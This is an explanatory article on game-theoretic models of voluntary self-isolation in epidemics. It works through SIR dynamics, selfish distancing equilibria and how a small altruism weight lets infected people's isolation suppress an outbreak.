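# Voluntary self-isolation in epidemics as a game, and the effect of weak altruism

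## Background: epidemics, games and altruism

In voluntary self-isolation, people who are infected, or believe they are, choose to sharply reduce their social contacts without a legal order to do so. It is one form of social distancing, a term for any voluntary reduction in contacts by healthy or infected people. Researchers study these choices by combining mathematical epidemiology, which describes how a disease spreads through a population, with game theory, which describes decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

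Healthy and infected people have different reasons to stay at home. A healthy person who does so lowers their own chance of catching the disease and also protects others. An infected person who isolates loses wages and company but gets no health benefit, because they already have the disease. The benefit goes entirely to the people they would otherwise have infected. *The theory of epidemics with altruism* (Lynch, Schnyder and colleagues, 2026) starts from this asymmetry and finds that even a very small concern for strangers can make isolation rational.

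### The SIR model

The usual starting point is the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The fractions s, i and r add up to one, and recovered people are immune. The model goes back to a 1927 paper by W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, complain that later authors often credit that paper with the SIR model and nothing more, when its theory was a good deal more general and let infectiousness vary with the time since infection. The simple version is enough for most work on behaviour. If time is counted in infectious periods, as Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025) count it in *Understanding Nash epidemics*, the equations for an epidemic in which nobody changes their behaviour are:

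ds/dt = −R0 · s · i

di/dt = R0 · s · i − i

dr/dt = i

The product s · i appears because a new infection requires a meeting between a susceptible person and an infected one. In the model, people mix at random, so doubling either group doubles the number of these meetings. The term −i in the second line represents recovery. On average, an infected person leaves the infected group after one unit of time.

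The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and behaves normally. Britton and Pardoux (2018), in *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community*, write it as the product of the rate at which an infected person meets others, the probability that a meeting passes on the infection, and the average length of the infectious period. If infected people meet ten others a day for six days and infect one in twenty of them, R0 is 3. If R0 is above 1, each early case causes more than one new case on average, and a large part of the community can catch the disease. If R0 is 1 or less, the chains of infection die out. Isolation reduces the first factor, the rate of meetings.

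As the epidemic goes on, more of the people an infected person meets are already immune, so the average case infects only R0 · s others, where s is the susceptible share of the population. That number falls to one when s reaches 1/R0. The share no longer susceptible at this point, 1 − 1/R0, is the herd immunity threshold, which is two thirds for R0 = 3.

Infections do not stop there. A large number of people are infected at that moment, and each of them still infects somewhat fewer than one other person, which adds up. The share s∞ that escapes infection altogether solves the final-size equation:

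s∞ = e^(−R0 · (1 − s∞))

Diekmann and colleagues explain the equation as a consistency condition. The left side is the fraction of people who escape infection. The right side is the probability that any one person escapes infection in an epidemic where a fraction 1 − s∞ catches the disease. In a large population the two must be equal. At R0 = 3 the solution is s∞ ≈ 0.06, so if nobody changes their behaviour, about 94% of the population catches the disease, which is 27 percentage points above the herd immunity threshold.

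Epidemiologists call this excess the overshoot. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model*, proved that in the basic model it can never exceed about 30% of the population, a maximum reached when R0 is about 2.15. They also made a rough comparison with the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil, which had few effective restrictions. With R0 at about 2.3, the model predicts an overshoot of 29%, and antibody data gave 30%. But the model puts the peak much too late, at the herd immunity threshold of 57% infected, whereas in the data only about 36% of residents had been infected when the wave peaked. Uneven mixing could cause this gap, as could people voluntarily reducing their contacts.

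Lynch and colleagues let people do that by adding two quantities to the equations: ks, the social activity that susceptible people choose, and ki, the social activity that infected people choose. Social activity is a person's contacts as a fraction of normal, from 0 for full isolation to 1 for normal life. The rate of new infections becomes R0 · ks · ki · s · i. Because ks and ki are multiplied, either group can slow the epidemic alone, and if both halve their contacts, transmission drops to a quarter.

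### Equilibrium, optimum and the gap between them

Game theorists usually answer such a question by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. *Game Theoretic Modelling of Infectious Disease Dynamics and Intervention Methods* (Chang, Piraveenan and colleagues, 2019) adds the condition that the players are perfectly rational, meaning that each maximises their own utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for them. Suppose every infected person in a town goes out as normal and cares only about themselves. This pattern is an equilibrium, because anyone who stayed at home instead would bear the burden of isolation and get nothing back. If all the infected people were selfish but isolated, the pattern would not be an equilibrium, because any of them would do better by going out.

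An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the town as a whole. The utilitarian optimum is the behaviour that minimises total harm, counting harm to each person equally. It is what a benevolent authority would choose if it could set every person's contacts. In the town above, the authority would keep an infected person at home whenever the infections this prevents would do more harm than the isolation does.

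The two patterns differ because of the infection externality, the harm that a person's contacts do to others through infection and that a selfish person ignores. Somebody with a fever who goes to a crowded wedding, for example, enjoys it but exposes the other guests to infection. Quaas, Meya and colleagues (2021), in *The social cost of contacts*, estimated the size of this externality in the first COVID-19 wave in Germany, using an SIR model fitted to official case numbers and a survey. A selfish person in their model cuts contacts until the last contact they give up is worth as much to them as the risk it carries for their own health. The planner applies the same rule but uses the social cost of an infection instead of the private one. In both scenarios the epidemic eventually holds steady, with each infected person infecting about one other. However, the planner first makes a drastic early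 cut in contacts that brings infections below 1 per 100,000 people, whereas selfish people let the disease settle at a much higher level. Deaths in the selfish equilibrium are about 20 times as high as under the planner.

We can learn little from that factor of 20 about whether people who know they are ill would stay at home without being made to, because Quaas and colleagues assume that every detected patient goes into strict quarantine and infects nobody further. Their comparison covers only the behaviour of healthy people and of people who do not yet know they are infected.

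### Games with millions of players

In an ordinary game each player reasons about each of the others, which is infeasible in a city of a million people. Lasry and Lions, and Huang, Malhamé and Caines, introduced mean-field games to approximate the Nash equilibrium in very large populations, as *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization* (2026) recounts. In a mean-field game each player responds only to the average behaviour of the rest.

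Suppose a healthy resident sees a forecast that 2% of the city will be infected next month. They take the forecast as given and decide how often to eat out. Every other resident does the same, and their combined decisions determine how many people are actually infected. The city is in equilibrium when people's responses to the forecast make it come true. *Behavioral patterns and mean-field games in epidemiological models* (2025) treats these two steps separately. One calculation finds the best contact rate for a single person while the course of the epidemic stays fixed. The full game is harder because the contact rates and the epidemic have to be solved for together.

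One person's effect on a huge epidemic is close to zero, so modellers normally drop it. This works for selfish players, but it removes an altruistic player's entire reason to isolate, because isolating then makes no difference to anyone else. Lynch and colleagues therefore keep the effect in their equations until the end. In a population of N people, one person's influence on the average course of the epidemic shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the number of people the altruist cares about grows in proportion to N. The two cancel, leaving a finite amount of harm that an infected person can prevent by isolating.

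### What altruism means here

The altruism weight, χ (the Greek letter chi), is how much a person counts a cost to one random other person, relative to the same cost to themselves. A person with weight χ tries to keep this sum as low as possible:

own costs + χ × (the costs of everyone else, added up)

The costs come from falling ill and from giving up contacts. A person with χ = 0 is selfish, because the second term vanishes, while a person with χ = 1 gives everyone else's costs the same weight as their own. The inverse, 1/χ, is the number of other people who together count as much as oneself. For example, somebody with χ = 0.01 would be indifferent between bearing a given cost and having 100 strangers each bear the same cost.

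Other authors use the word "altruism" for other quantities, so their values cannot be compared directly with χ. Quaas and colleagues place a person on a scale between the selfish choice and the planner's choice. On that scale, a value of 0.2 means that a fifth of the weight in the decision goes to the planner's estimate of the harm, which already adds up the harm to the whole population. A χ of 0.2 is the weight given to each stranger, so it can dominate a decision when many strangers are at risk.

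Altruism in the sense of χ also means concern for what happens to others, not enjoyment of being seen to help. Either motive can keep a person at home, but someone who cares about outcomes isolates less when there is nobody left to infect, for example because all their contacts are immune, whereas someone who enjoys approval isolates less when no one is watching. Researchers can seldom tell the two motives apart from survey answers. In March 2020, Quaas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 Germans on why they were reducing contacts and taking other precautions. On average, respondents attributed 52% of their reason to protecting themselves and their household, 30% to protecting family and close friends, and 18% to protecting other people. Some of that 18% may reflect a wish to look responsible. It also can't be read as χ = 0.18, because it is a share of a motive and is spread over an unknown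 number of strangers.

### A one-step rule for isolating

The definition of χ already gives a rough rule for when an infected person should stay at home. Let isolating cost them c. Let going out infect m people who would otherwise have stayed healthy, and let each infection do harm h. Going out then saves c for the infected person and costs others m · h, which the infected person counts at χ · m · h. They isolate when the second amount is larger:

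χ > c / (m · h)

A selfish person, with χ = 0, never meets this condition as long as isolation costs anything.

In this example, the unit of cost is full isolation for one infectious period, so c = 1. One infection is five times as bad, so h = 5, the value Lynch and colleagues use in most of their calculations. With R0 = 3 and an almost wholly susceptible population, m = 3. The threshold is then 1/(3 × 5) = 1/15, or about 0.07, so an infected person should stay at home if they give a stranger's wellbeing more than 1/15 of the weight they give their own. The threshold is higher when fewer infections are still avoidable. If someone notices their symptoms only after infecting two of their three contacts, m falls to 1 and the threshold rises to 1/5.

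The rule counts only direct infections. Those three people go on to infect others, and once an altruist counts the whole chain, the weight they need can be far smaller. The rule also ignores infections that isolation only delays. If the epidemic is going to reach 94% of the population regardless, most of the people whom one patient avoids infecting will later catch the disease from someone else, so the true m is well below three and the weight needed is larger. The benefit of isolating therefore depends on whether other infected people isolate too. In *Reply to Sun*, an answer to a critic of the altruism theory, Schnyder, Lynch and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that even highly altruistic people need not distance themselves if the rest of the population does not.

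### Kinds of evidence

Theory and simulation can show what would be rational under stated assumptions, and how the epidemic would then develop. In the same reply, Schnyder and colleagues say they aim to find how well-informed, rational people would act if they knew the effects and costs of their actions. Data are needed to establish whether people do act that way, and there is reason to doubt it. Chang and colleagues note that players in experiments depart substantially from Nash predictions because they lack information or the time and capacity to work out the best choice. Experiments in which participants play an infection game for money can test one cause at a time, but nobody in them falls ill. Surveys and field data come from real epidemics, where fear, law, sick pay and altruism act together and are hard to separate. Observations of animals can help show whether isolation when sick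 could have evolved, provided researchers can distinguish it from an animal being too weak to move.

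## Theory: what purely selfish people do

Models of purely selfish populations predict that healthy people will do a good deal of social distancing, but that people who know they are infected will do none. They also predict that, without a vaccine, the epidemic will continue until it reaches herd immunity. These predictions are the baseline for judging the effect of altruism.

### Distancing as a game over the whole epidemic

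In *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic*, Reluga (2010) treated distancing as a differential game, in which players can change their behavior at every moment. In most earlier epidemic games, researchers had looked for one steady choice, which suits distancing badly because the risk of infection rises and falls during an epidemic.

In Reluga's game, each healthy person decides how much money, time and company to give up each day to distance themselves from others. Giving up more lowers the risk of infection, with diminishing returns. Becoming infected causes a fixed loss. People mix at random, and they all know how far the epidemic has spread and when, if ever, a free, perfect vaccine will arrive.

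The number of people infected today depends on what everyone did earlier, so the calculation of infections has to run forward from the first cases. But the value of staying healthy today depends on future risks, so that calculation has to run backward from the end. To solve both together, Reluga picked a possible final state, computed backward from it, and adjusted it until the computation arrived at the right starting conditions.

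In the resulting equilibrium, nobody distances at first because the risk is too small to justify it. Distancing starts partway into the epidemic and stops before the last cases have recovered, which lowers the peak and prolongs the epidemic. If distancing is too burdensome relative to an infection, nobody does it. When people expect a vaccine soon enough, they start distancing earlier and continue until it arrives.

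Reluga found that without a vaccine, distancing saves a person at most 30% of the cost of one infection, and that it saves the most when R0 is around 2. The saving is limited because an epidemic among selfish people still has to reach the herd immunity threshold if no vaccine arrives. Distancing can therefore prevent at most the overshoot, meaning the infections beyond that threshold, which Nguyen and colleagues showed is no more than about 30% of the population. Distancing also has its own cost, which reduces the saving further.

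### An exact solution

Reluga found equilibria mostly by numerical computation. *Understanding Nash epidemics*, by Schnyder and colleagues, solves a similar game exactly. It assumes that people know how common the infection is, for example from sewage testing, but not whether they themselves are susceptible, infected or recovered. This suits a disease with many silent infections and severe eventual harm, and the paper gives HIV as an example. Since nobody knows their own status, everyone chooses the same level of social activity, k, and bears the burden of distancing.

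Each person tries to minimise the sum of two costs:

α × (probability of catching the disease) + the total over time of (1 − k)²

The infection cost α is the harm of one infection relative to the harm of full isolation for one infectious period. The second term is the harm of distancing. It grows with the square of the reduction in contacts, so halving one's contacts for one infectious period does a quarter as much harm as giving them all up.

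The solution depends on how much worse off a person is for being infected now. An infected person can expect to bear the cost α, whatever they do, so the value of being infected is constant at −α. A susceptible person may also catch the disease later. If s is the susceptible share now and s_f is the share still susceptible at the end, the probability of later infection is (s − s_f)/s, and the value of being susceptible is:

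−α · (s − s_f)/s

Both values leave out losses from future distancing, which are the same in either state. Avoiding infection today is worth the difference between them, α · s_f/s. If 80% of the population is susceptible now and 20% will never be infected, a susceptible person who avoids infection today still has a three in four chance of being infected later. Avoiding infection today is therefore worth only a quarter of α.

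The chance of catching the disease in a short period is proportional to R0 · k · i for a susceptible person, and the probability that the person is susceptible is s. Multiplying these by α · s_f/s gives an expected loss of R0 · α · s_f · i · k, in which s has cancelled out. A little more activity therefore adds R0 · α · s_f · i to the expected loss and saves 2(1 − k) in distancing costs. The best choice makes the two equal:

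k = 1 − (R0 · α · s_f / 2) · i

In words, people reduce their contacts in proportion to the cost of an infection and to the share of the population infected at that moment. (Schnyder and colleagues write the rule for the transmission rate, which is R0 times the activity used here, and they scale the infection cost differently. In their notation it reads R0 − (α · s_f/2) · i.)

If the infectious period is a week, α = 100 means that an infection is about as bad as two years of complete isolation. With this α and R0 = 4, about 23% of people escape infection, so the rule becomes k = 1 − 46i. When 1% of the population is infected, people give up 46% of their contacts. When 0.1% is infected, they give up less than 5%.

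Schnyder and colleagues suggest that officials could teach the public this rule, because it is simple and following it is in each person's own interest. The proportionality is easy to grasp, but applying the rule exactly also requires knowing s_f, which depends on what everybody does for the rest of the epidemic.

The exact solution depends on how the model counts costs. Olson and Reluga (2026), in *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics*, call its assumptions about costs and information mathematically convenient but "conceptually debatable". Recovered people, for instance, still bear the cost of avoiding a disease they can no longer catch. Schnyder and colleagues compared their results with numerical solutions for people who know their status, and found similar epidemics. The main difference is that distancing is strictest exactly at the peak of infections in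 their model, but shortly after the peak when people know they are susceptible. The model also leaves out the fact that going out is worth more when other people are out too. This omission may matter more, since including the effect can produce several equilibria instead of one.

### How the response grows with the cost of infection

When the cost of an infection, α in the units used here, is very high, the share of people infected at any one time peaks at about 2(R0 − 1)/(R0 · α), and the total share infected exceeds the herd immunity threshold by about 2/α. Doubling the cost of an infection therefore halves both the peak and the excess.

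With R0 = 4 and α = 100, infections peak at about 1.5% of the population, compared with 40% if nobody reacts. Total infections fall much less, from 98% of the population to about 77%, which is just above the herd immunity threshold of 75%.

When the cost of infection is low, selfish people hardly change their behavior. Schnyder and colleagues calculate two crossover costs. At the lower one, distancing starts to reduce the peak noticeably, and at the higher one it also starts to reduce total cases. In the units used here, they are about 3.7 and 8.7 for R0 = 4, and about 4.4 and 7.3 for R0 = 3. The earlier example of the one-step rule used an infection cost of 5, which lies between the two values for R0 = 3. In that case, selfish people would lower the peak somewhat, but nearly as many would catch the disease as if no one had distanced.

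Distancing lowers the total cost less than it lowers the peak. In the limit of very costly infections, the formula for total cost per person at R0 = 4 gives 0.95 times the cost of one infection, with 0.75 from illness and 0.20 from distancing. If nobody reacts, the total is 0.98. Distancing therefore prevents many infections but costs nearly as much as it saves. At R0 = 2 it helps more, reducing the total from 0.80 to 0.58.

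### Why the epidemic runs to herd immunity

Suppose a selfish population has pushed infections down to a very low level while most people are still susceptible. The chance of catching the disease is then tiny, so by the rule above people go back to nearly normal contacts. With so many people susceptible, each case then infects more than one other person, and infections rise again. The epidemic can only end for good once enough people are immune that it would shrink even under normal behaviour, that is, once the susceptible share is 1/R0 or below.

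For the same reason, selfish people never distance hard enough to eliminate the disease early. Schnyder and colleagues show that activity never falls below 1/R0, even in the limit where infection is extremely harmful. At that level, while almost everyone is still susceptible, each case infects about one other person, so infections hold steady. *Static and Dynamic Inefficiencies in an Optimizing Model of Epidemics*, by Garibaldi, Moen and Pissarides (2020), reports a similar result, in which self-interested people delay herd immunity and reduce total infections to about the minimum.

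A vaccine can change this outcome because it gives people a date when they can stop distancing. Full isolation until then costs one unit per infectious period, so its total cost is comparable to that of an infection when the planning horizon tf is about equal to α. Schnyder and colleagues therefore expect their solution to fail when tf is shorter than α. With α = 100 and a week-long infectious period, this would happen if a vaccine were expected within about two years. They leave this case out because it makes the mathematics much harder.

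### When infected people's behaviour also counts

In the exact solution above, transmission to a person depends only on that person's own activity. In reality it also depends on what the infected person does. Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Self-organized social distancing during epidemics*, extended the solution to cover both, by writing the reproduction number under changed behaviour as:

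R0 · ks^x · ki^y

The exponents x and y measure how strongly the behaviour of susceptible and infected people affects transmission. People still don't know their own status, so they all choose the same activity k. When x + y = 1, the equilibrium is:

k = 1 − x · (R0 · α · s_f / 2) · i

This is the earlier rule multiplied by x. If only the healthy person's behaviour matters, x is 1 and the result is the same as before. If both people's behaviour matters equally, x is one half, and an infection must be twice as bad before people start to react.

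If x is 0, only the infected person's behaviour affects transmission. Healthy people cannot lower their own risk by distancing, and infected people have nothing left to gain from it, so nobody distances, however dangerous the disease. This happens even though people could stop the epidemic if they all cut their contacts.

In the extension, selfish people can end up better off overall when their own precautions work less well. For R0 = 3 and very costly infections, the formula gives a total cost per person of 0.82 times the cost of one infection at x = 1, but 0.74 times at x = 1/2. Two thirds of the population catch the disease in both cases. At x = 1, people distance more to try to be among the third who escape infection, but that third does not grow, so the extra distancing mostly delays infections and doubles the cost of distancing.

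However, the extended solution is not always a Nash equilibrium. For R0 above 2, Schnyder and colleagues find that it fails at high infection costs if x is below (R0 − 2)/(R0 − 1), which is two thirds for R0 = 4. When x is below 1, the last contacts a person gives up reduce the risk more than the first ones did, so someone who has partly cut their contacts may do better by changing their behaviour sharply. Schnyder and colleagues do not know what equilibrium, if any, replaces their solution there. They consider equal influence, x = 1/2, the most representative of real diseases, and at that value the solution is a Nash equilibrium for every infection cost only if R0 is 3 or less.

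### Why a selfish person who knows they are infected goes out

Now suppose that an infected person knows their status and chooses their own activity, ki. Their expected cost from this moment on is:

α + the total of (1 − ki)² until recovery

The first term is the cost of the illness. It does not depend on ki, because seeing other people neither prolongs the illness nor makes it worse, and recovery brings immunity. The second term is zero if the person lives normally and positive if they give up any contacts. The total cost is therefore lowest at ki = 1, which is normal life.

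The proof does not depend on what anyone else does, so living normally is best for the infected person whether or not others isolate, and whether the disease is rare or widespread. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy, which is a stronger property than being part of a Nash equilibrium. A higher infection cost, α, makes healthy people more careful, but it does not change the infected person's best choice because α is the same for them whether they go out or stay at home.

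If immunity wore off, an infected person would have some selfish reason to keep the disease rare, but in a city of a million people, isolating would barely change their own future risk. Someone with a high fever may also stay in bed because going out is unpleasant. Modellers can include that effect in R0, as Schnyder and colleagues point out, since it lowers contacts by the same amount in every outbreak and does not depend on concern for others.

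Selfish people can therefore become more dangerous to others when they learn that they are infected. In the extended solution, when the behaviour of both sides affects transmission, infected people keep distancing because they think they might still be susceptible, which incidentally protects the people around them. A positive test removes their only reason to be careful. People who learn from a test that they have recovered also return to normal life, but they can no longer infect anybody.

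### How much selfishness costs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Bethune and Korinek (2020), in *COVID-19 infection externalities*, fitted an SIR model to the United States. They estimated that a selfish person counts the cost of one more infection as about $80,000, while the cost to society is about $286,000. The difference is the infection externality. In their model, when everyone acts selfishly, healthy people's caution slows the spread, but the disease ends only through herd immunity. A planner who can identify infected people restricts their contacts and eliminates the disease quickly, with a much milder recession.

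The $80,000 gives a healthy person a reason to avoid infection. An infected person no longer has that reason, so staying at home has no private benefit for them. The planner's policy therefore differs most from selfish behaviour in how it treats infected people.

Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer (2021), in *Internal and External Effects of Social Distancing in a Pandemic*, put the total expected cost of COVID-19 in the United States at $12,700 per person in their selfish equilibrium and $8,100 under the best policy, 36% lower. They also checked the model against daily data from March to June 2020 and found that selfish caution was consistent with much of the observed fall in social activity. This supports the idea that healthy people distance for their own sake, though a match with total activity can't show why any particular person stayed at home.

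The best policy in their model starts distancing immediately and continues it for a long time or until a treatment arrives. It is never extremely strict, and it lowers total cost because the benefit of fewer deaths exceeds the cost of more distancing. Their gap looks much smaller than the one Quaas and colleagues found for Germany, where selfish behaviour led to about 20 times as many deaths. This is partly because total costs include the planner's large spending on distancing, while a count of deaths does not. These estimates all come from the first wave or soon after, and the dollar figures in particular are of little use for judging COVID-19 today.

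Schnyder and colleagues, however, describe selfish behaviour as relatively close to the optimum, and Reluga's preliminary calculations suggested that the two converge as R0 grows. Both were considering epidemics that end in herd immunity, where even a perfect planner cannot keep the share of people infected below 1 − 1/R0. In the models that find a large gap between selfish and optimal behaviour, the planner can eliminate the disease or hold it down until a treatment arrives. How much harm selfishness does therefore depends heavily on whether avoiding infections now prevents them or only postpones them.

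In one case the gap disappears. Olson and Reluga studied a disease from which nobody recovers, so infected people stay infectious until a vaccine ends the outbreak. Healthy people can protect themselves perfectly by isolating, but they bear a fixed loss for each day they do so. Olson and Reluga prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, in which healthy people live normally at first and then isolate completely until the vaccine comes. If everyone's only choice is when to start isolating, the date that is best for each person is also best for the population.

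The reason is that all healthy people isolate at the same moment. Someone who waits slightly longer and catches the disease becomes one more source of infection, but by then all other healthy people have isolated, so the delay harms only the person who waited. Olson and Reluga say the result will not fully hold for diseases from which people recover, because the risk of infection then falls as well as rises. The result also doesn't support selfish behaviour by infected people, because only healthy people choose strategies in the game, and a person who knows they are infected stops taking precautions at once.

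## Theory: what changes when people give others a small weight

A selfish person who knows they are infected does best by living normally, however dangerous the disease is. In the model of Lynch and colleagues, this stops being true once people give strangers' welfare a small weight. The population can then settle into either of two stable patterns. In one, infected people isolate and the disease never spreads widely. In the other, they go out and most of the population catches it.

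The model keeps most of the assumptions of the games with selfish players. Everyone is identical, mixes at random and knows how the epidemic will develop. People know at once when they are infected, and recovery brings lasting immunity. At time tf, a perfect vaccine immunizes everyone still susceptible.

### One person and the rest of the population

Lynch and colleagues model one representative person separately from everybody else. Because nobody knows in advance whether or when they will catch the disease, the model follows the probability p_s that this person is susceptible and the probability p_i that they are infected. The person chooses two levels of social activity, κs (Greek kappa) while susceptible and κi while infected. The population has its own susceptible and infected shares, s and i, and its own activity levels, ks and ki, which the person cannot control directly.

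In a population of N people, the equations are:

ds/dt = −R0 · ks · s · [(1 − 1/N) · ki · i + (1/N) · κi · p_i]

di/dt = R0 · ks · s · [(1 − 1/N) · ki · i + (1/N) · κi · p_i] − i

dp_s/dt = −R0 · κs · p_s · ki · i

dp_i/dt = R0 · κs · p_s · ki · i − p_i

The last two lines give the person's own risk, which depends on how active they are while healthy and on how many infected people are out. The square brackets in the first two lines contain the sources of infection for everybody else. Nearly all of this infection comes from the rest of the population, but a share of 1/N comes from this one person and depends on κi. Staying at home while infected makes that last term smaller.

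### The costs an altruist counts

At each moment, the person bears these costs:

α · p_i + p_s · (κs − 1)² + p_i · (κi − 1)²

The first term is the harm of being ill. It builds up at rate α during the illness, which lasts one unit of time on average, so the average harm per infection is α. The other two terms are the losses from giving up contacts while susceptible and while infected, which again grow with the square of the reduction in contacts.

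An altruist adds the same three costs for each of the other N − 1 people, multiplied by the altruism weight:

χ · (N − 1) · [α · i + s · (ks − 1)² + i · (ki − 1)²]

The person chooses κs and κi over the whole epidemic to minimize the sum of both expressions. For anyone still infected when the vaccine arrives, the model adds the rest of their illness to the total. Altruists in this model care about other people's lost contacts as well as their illnesses, so an outbreak that forces healthy strangers to stay at home also counts as harm.

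### Why one person's effect has to stay in the equations

In a city of a million people, an infected person who lives normally early in the epidemic infects three others when R0 = 3. If each infection does harm of 5, the direct harm is 15, and the average cost per resident rises by 0.000015. A person with χ = 0.01 multiplies this average by χ · (N − 1), which is about 10,000, and so counts the harm as 0.15. In a city of ten million, the average cost rises by a tenth as much, but the multiplier is ten times larger, so the altruist still counts the harm as 0.15.

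This is why Lynch and colleagues let N go to infinity only after working out the person's best choices. Taking the limit first would have removed the 1/N term from the first two equations and made other people's costs a fixed amount. An infected person would then live normally at any value of χ, even χ = 1.

*Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization* analyzes a model of this kind. In the basic version, people bear a cost for departing from official guidelines on contacts, and infected people follow their guideline exactly. Another version adds a cost that rises with the share of the population infected, to represent people's awareness of the epidemic. Healthy people then keep getting vaccinated for longer, but the formula for infected people's contacts stays the same. This added cost represents worry about the epidemic more than altruism, but the mathematical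 problem is the same, because each player is too small to affect the share infected.

### Finding the equilibrium

To find the best choices, Lynch and colleagues use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard method for problems in which today's decision has later consequences. It attaches a shadow cost to each quantity in the equations. For example, the shadow cost of infections in the population measures how much one more infection now would add to the costs the person cares about from now until the end. Once the shadow costs are known, finding the best activity at any moment only requires comparing the contacts given up then with the future harm avoided.

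As in Reluga's game, the epidemic has to be calculated forward in time and the shadow costs backward. Lynch and colleagues use a forward-backward sweep, in which a computer starts with a guess at everyone's activity, does both calculations, improves the guess and repeats until the guess stops changing. If there is more than one equilibrium, the starting guess can determine which one the computer finds.

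As in other mean-field games, Lynch and colleagues first find one person's best response to everybody else's behaviour, then require the population to behave the same way.

For an infected person, the condition for the best choice works out as:

ki = 1 − (R0 · ks · s / 2) · χ · D

If the right side is negative, the person isolates completely. D is the increase in everyone's total costs if one more person catches the disease now instead of staying healthy. The factor R0 · ks · s is the rate at which an infected person with normal contacts would infect others. When χ = 0, the formula gives ki = 1, which means a selfish person keeps normal contacts.

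D counts all later infections that would not otherwise have happened, so its size depends on what other infected people do. This makes two very different equilibria possible.

### The two equilibria

Lynch and colleagues calculated the equilibria for α = 5, R0 = 3 and tf = 100 over a wide range of altruism weights and initial outbreaks. If the infectious period is one week, tf = 100 means that the vaccine arrives after about two years.

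In the Indefinite Suppression equilibrium, infected people isolate strongly and healthy people live almost normally. Infected people give up all their contacts at χ = 1 and about two thirds of them at the lowest altruism weight that supports this equilibrium. Giving up two thirds is enough because it reduces the number of people each case infects from three to one. Any stricter isolation makes infections fall from the beginning. Suppression therefore doesn't require infected people to give up all contact, which would be impossible for most people who live with others. Lynch and colleagues report that the results hardly change if people cannot reduce their activity to very low levels.

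Infected people's activity also stays almost constant until shortly before the vaccine arrives, when it rises quickly. By then, each infection has little time to lead to others, so there is less harm to prevent. Before this rise, people can follow the simple rule of cutting their contacts drastically when infected. They would not need to do the long computer calculation used to find this behaviour.

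In the Herd Immunity equilibrium, infected people hardly isolate unless the outbreak is very large at the start. Healthy people reduce their contacts moderately to protect themselves. Fewer people are infected in total than if nobody reacted, but most still catch the disease. This closely resembles the selfish equilibrium, even though people give some weight to others.

Within each equilibrium, the outcome barely changes with χ. A population just above the critical altruism χc does nearly as well as one in which everyone cares equally about everyone, but just below χc only Herd Immunity exists, and the outcome is far worse. If people notice the outbreak early, χc can be as low as about 0.00001. Herd Immunity disappears when χ exceeds about 0.07, the level at which a person gives about 14 strangers together as much weight as themselves. Between χc and this level, both equilibria exist.

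### How both can exist at the same altruism weight

The formula for ki lets us check this by hand for χ = 0.01, a value between the two limits. The example is a city of ten million with 100 infected people, long before a vaccine arrives.

Start with a city in which infected people isolate. If they all reduce their activity to ki, each case infects 3 · ki others on average. A single infection then leads to a chain of 1/(1 − 3 · ki) infections, counting the first. Each of these people bears the illness and the cost of isolating, so:

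D = [5 + (1 − ki)²] / (1 − 3 · ki)

Putting this into the formula for ki gives an activity of about 0.29 and a D of about 47. Each case then infects about 0.88 others, and a chain contains 8 or 9 infections on average. The outbreak ends after infecting fewer than 900 of the ten million residents. Healthy people's risk is so low that, by the corresponding formula for κs, they would give up fewer than one in 30,000 of their contacts.

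Now suppose that nobody in the same city isolates and, for simplicity, that healthy people live normally too. About 94% of residents will then catch the disease, so most of the people whom one patient avoids infecting will catch it from someone else. By the final-size equation, preventing one early infection lowers the eventual total by only about 0.07 infections. D is therefore about 0.07 × 5, or 0.36, and under the formula an infected person with χ = 0.01 gives up only about half of one percent of their contacts.

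The same sacrifice therefore prevents far more infections in the contained city than in the other. An infected person who cuts their activity from 1 to 0.29 directly avoids infecting about two people. In the contained city, where other infected people isolate, this prevents about 18 infections in total, because each of the two would have started a chain. In the other city, where nobody else isolates, it prevents about 0.15. The altruist gives up 0.5 in either city, but counts the harm avoided as 1.0 in the contained city and less than 0.01 in the other.

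Other people's isolation can make it worthwhile for infected altruists to isolate too, but healthy selfish people respond to each other in the opposite way. *Joint economic and epidemiological modelling of alternative pandemic response strategies* (2025) explains that if most people are more active than in the selfish equilibrium, one person's best response is to be less active. If others are more careful, that person can go out more. One person's caution replaces another's, which pulls behaviour back toward a single pattern.

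But if all other infected people isolated completely, any chain would stop after one infection, and D would be only 6 (5 for the illness and 1 for the isolation). A person with χ = 0.01 would then give up just 9% of their contacts. The reason to isolate is strongest when others do just about enough to contain the disease, because then a single infection can start a long chain. People with little altruism therefore end up isolating only slightly more than containment requires.

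The calculation also suggests why Herd Immunity disappears at higher altruism. Someone with a larger χ reduces their contacts somewhat even when nobody else does. When everybody with that weight does the same, the epidemic shrinks and more people never catch the disease. Not infecting someone is then more likely to protect them for good, so D rises and infected people isolate more. Above some value of χ, this process continues until the disease is contained.

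### Equal concern and the utilitarian optimum

At χ = 1, each person tries to minimise the total cost to the population, as a utilitarian planner would. But each person can change only their own behaviour, whereas the planner can change everybody's at once.

*From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) explains how an individual player's problem differs from a social planner's in mean-field games generally. One player's change of behaviour doesn't affect the population but the planner's does, so the planner's equations contain an extra term for each person's effect on the others. Lynch and colleagues include this effect in the individual's decision by keeping the 1/N term. At χ = 1 this effect has its full weight, and the altruist's equations are the same as the planner's.

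The utilitarian optimum is a Nash equilibrium for people with χ = 1. They want the lowest total cost, and when everyone follows the planner's best pattern, the total is already as low as it can be, so none of them has a reason to change. A selfish player does have a reason to change, and Carmona and colleagues call the amount that one player can save by doing so the Price of Instability. In an epidemic, a selfish infected person who leaves the optimum saves the whole cost of isolating.

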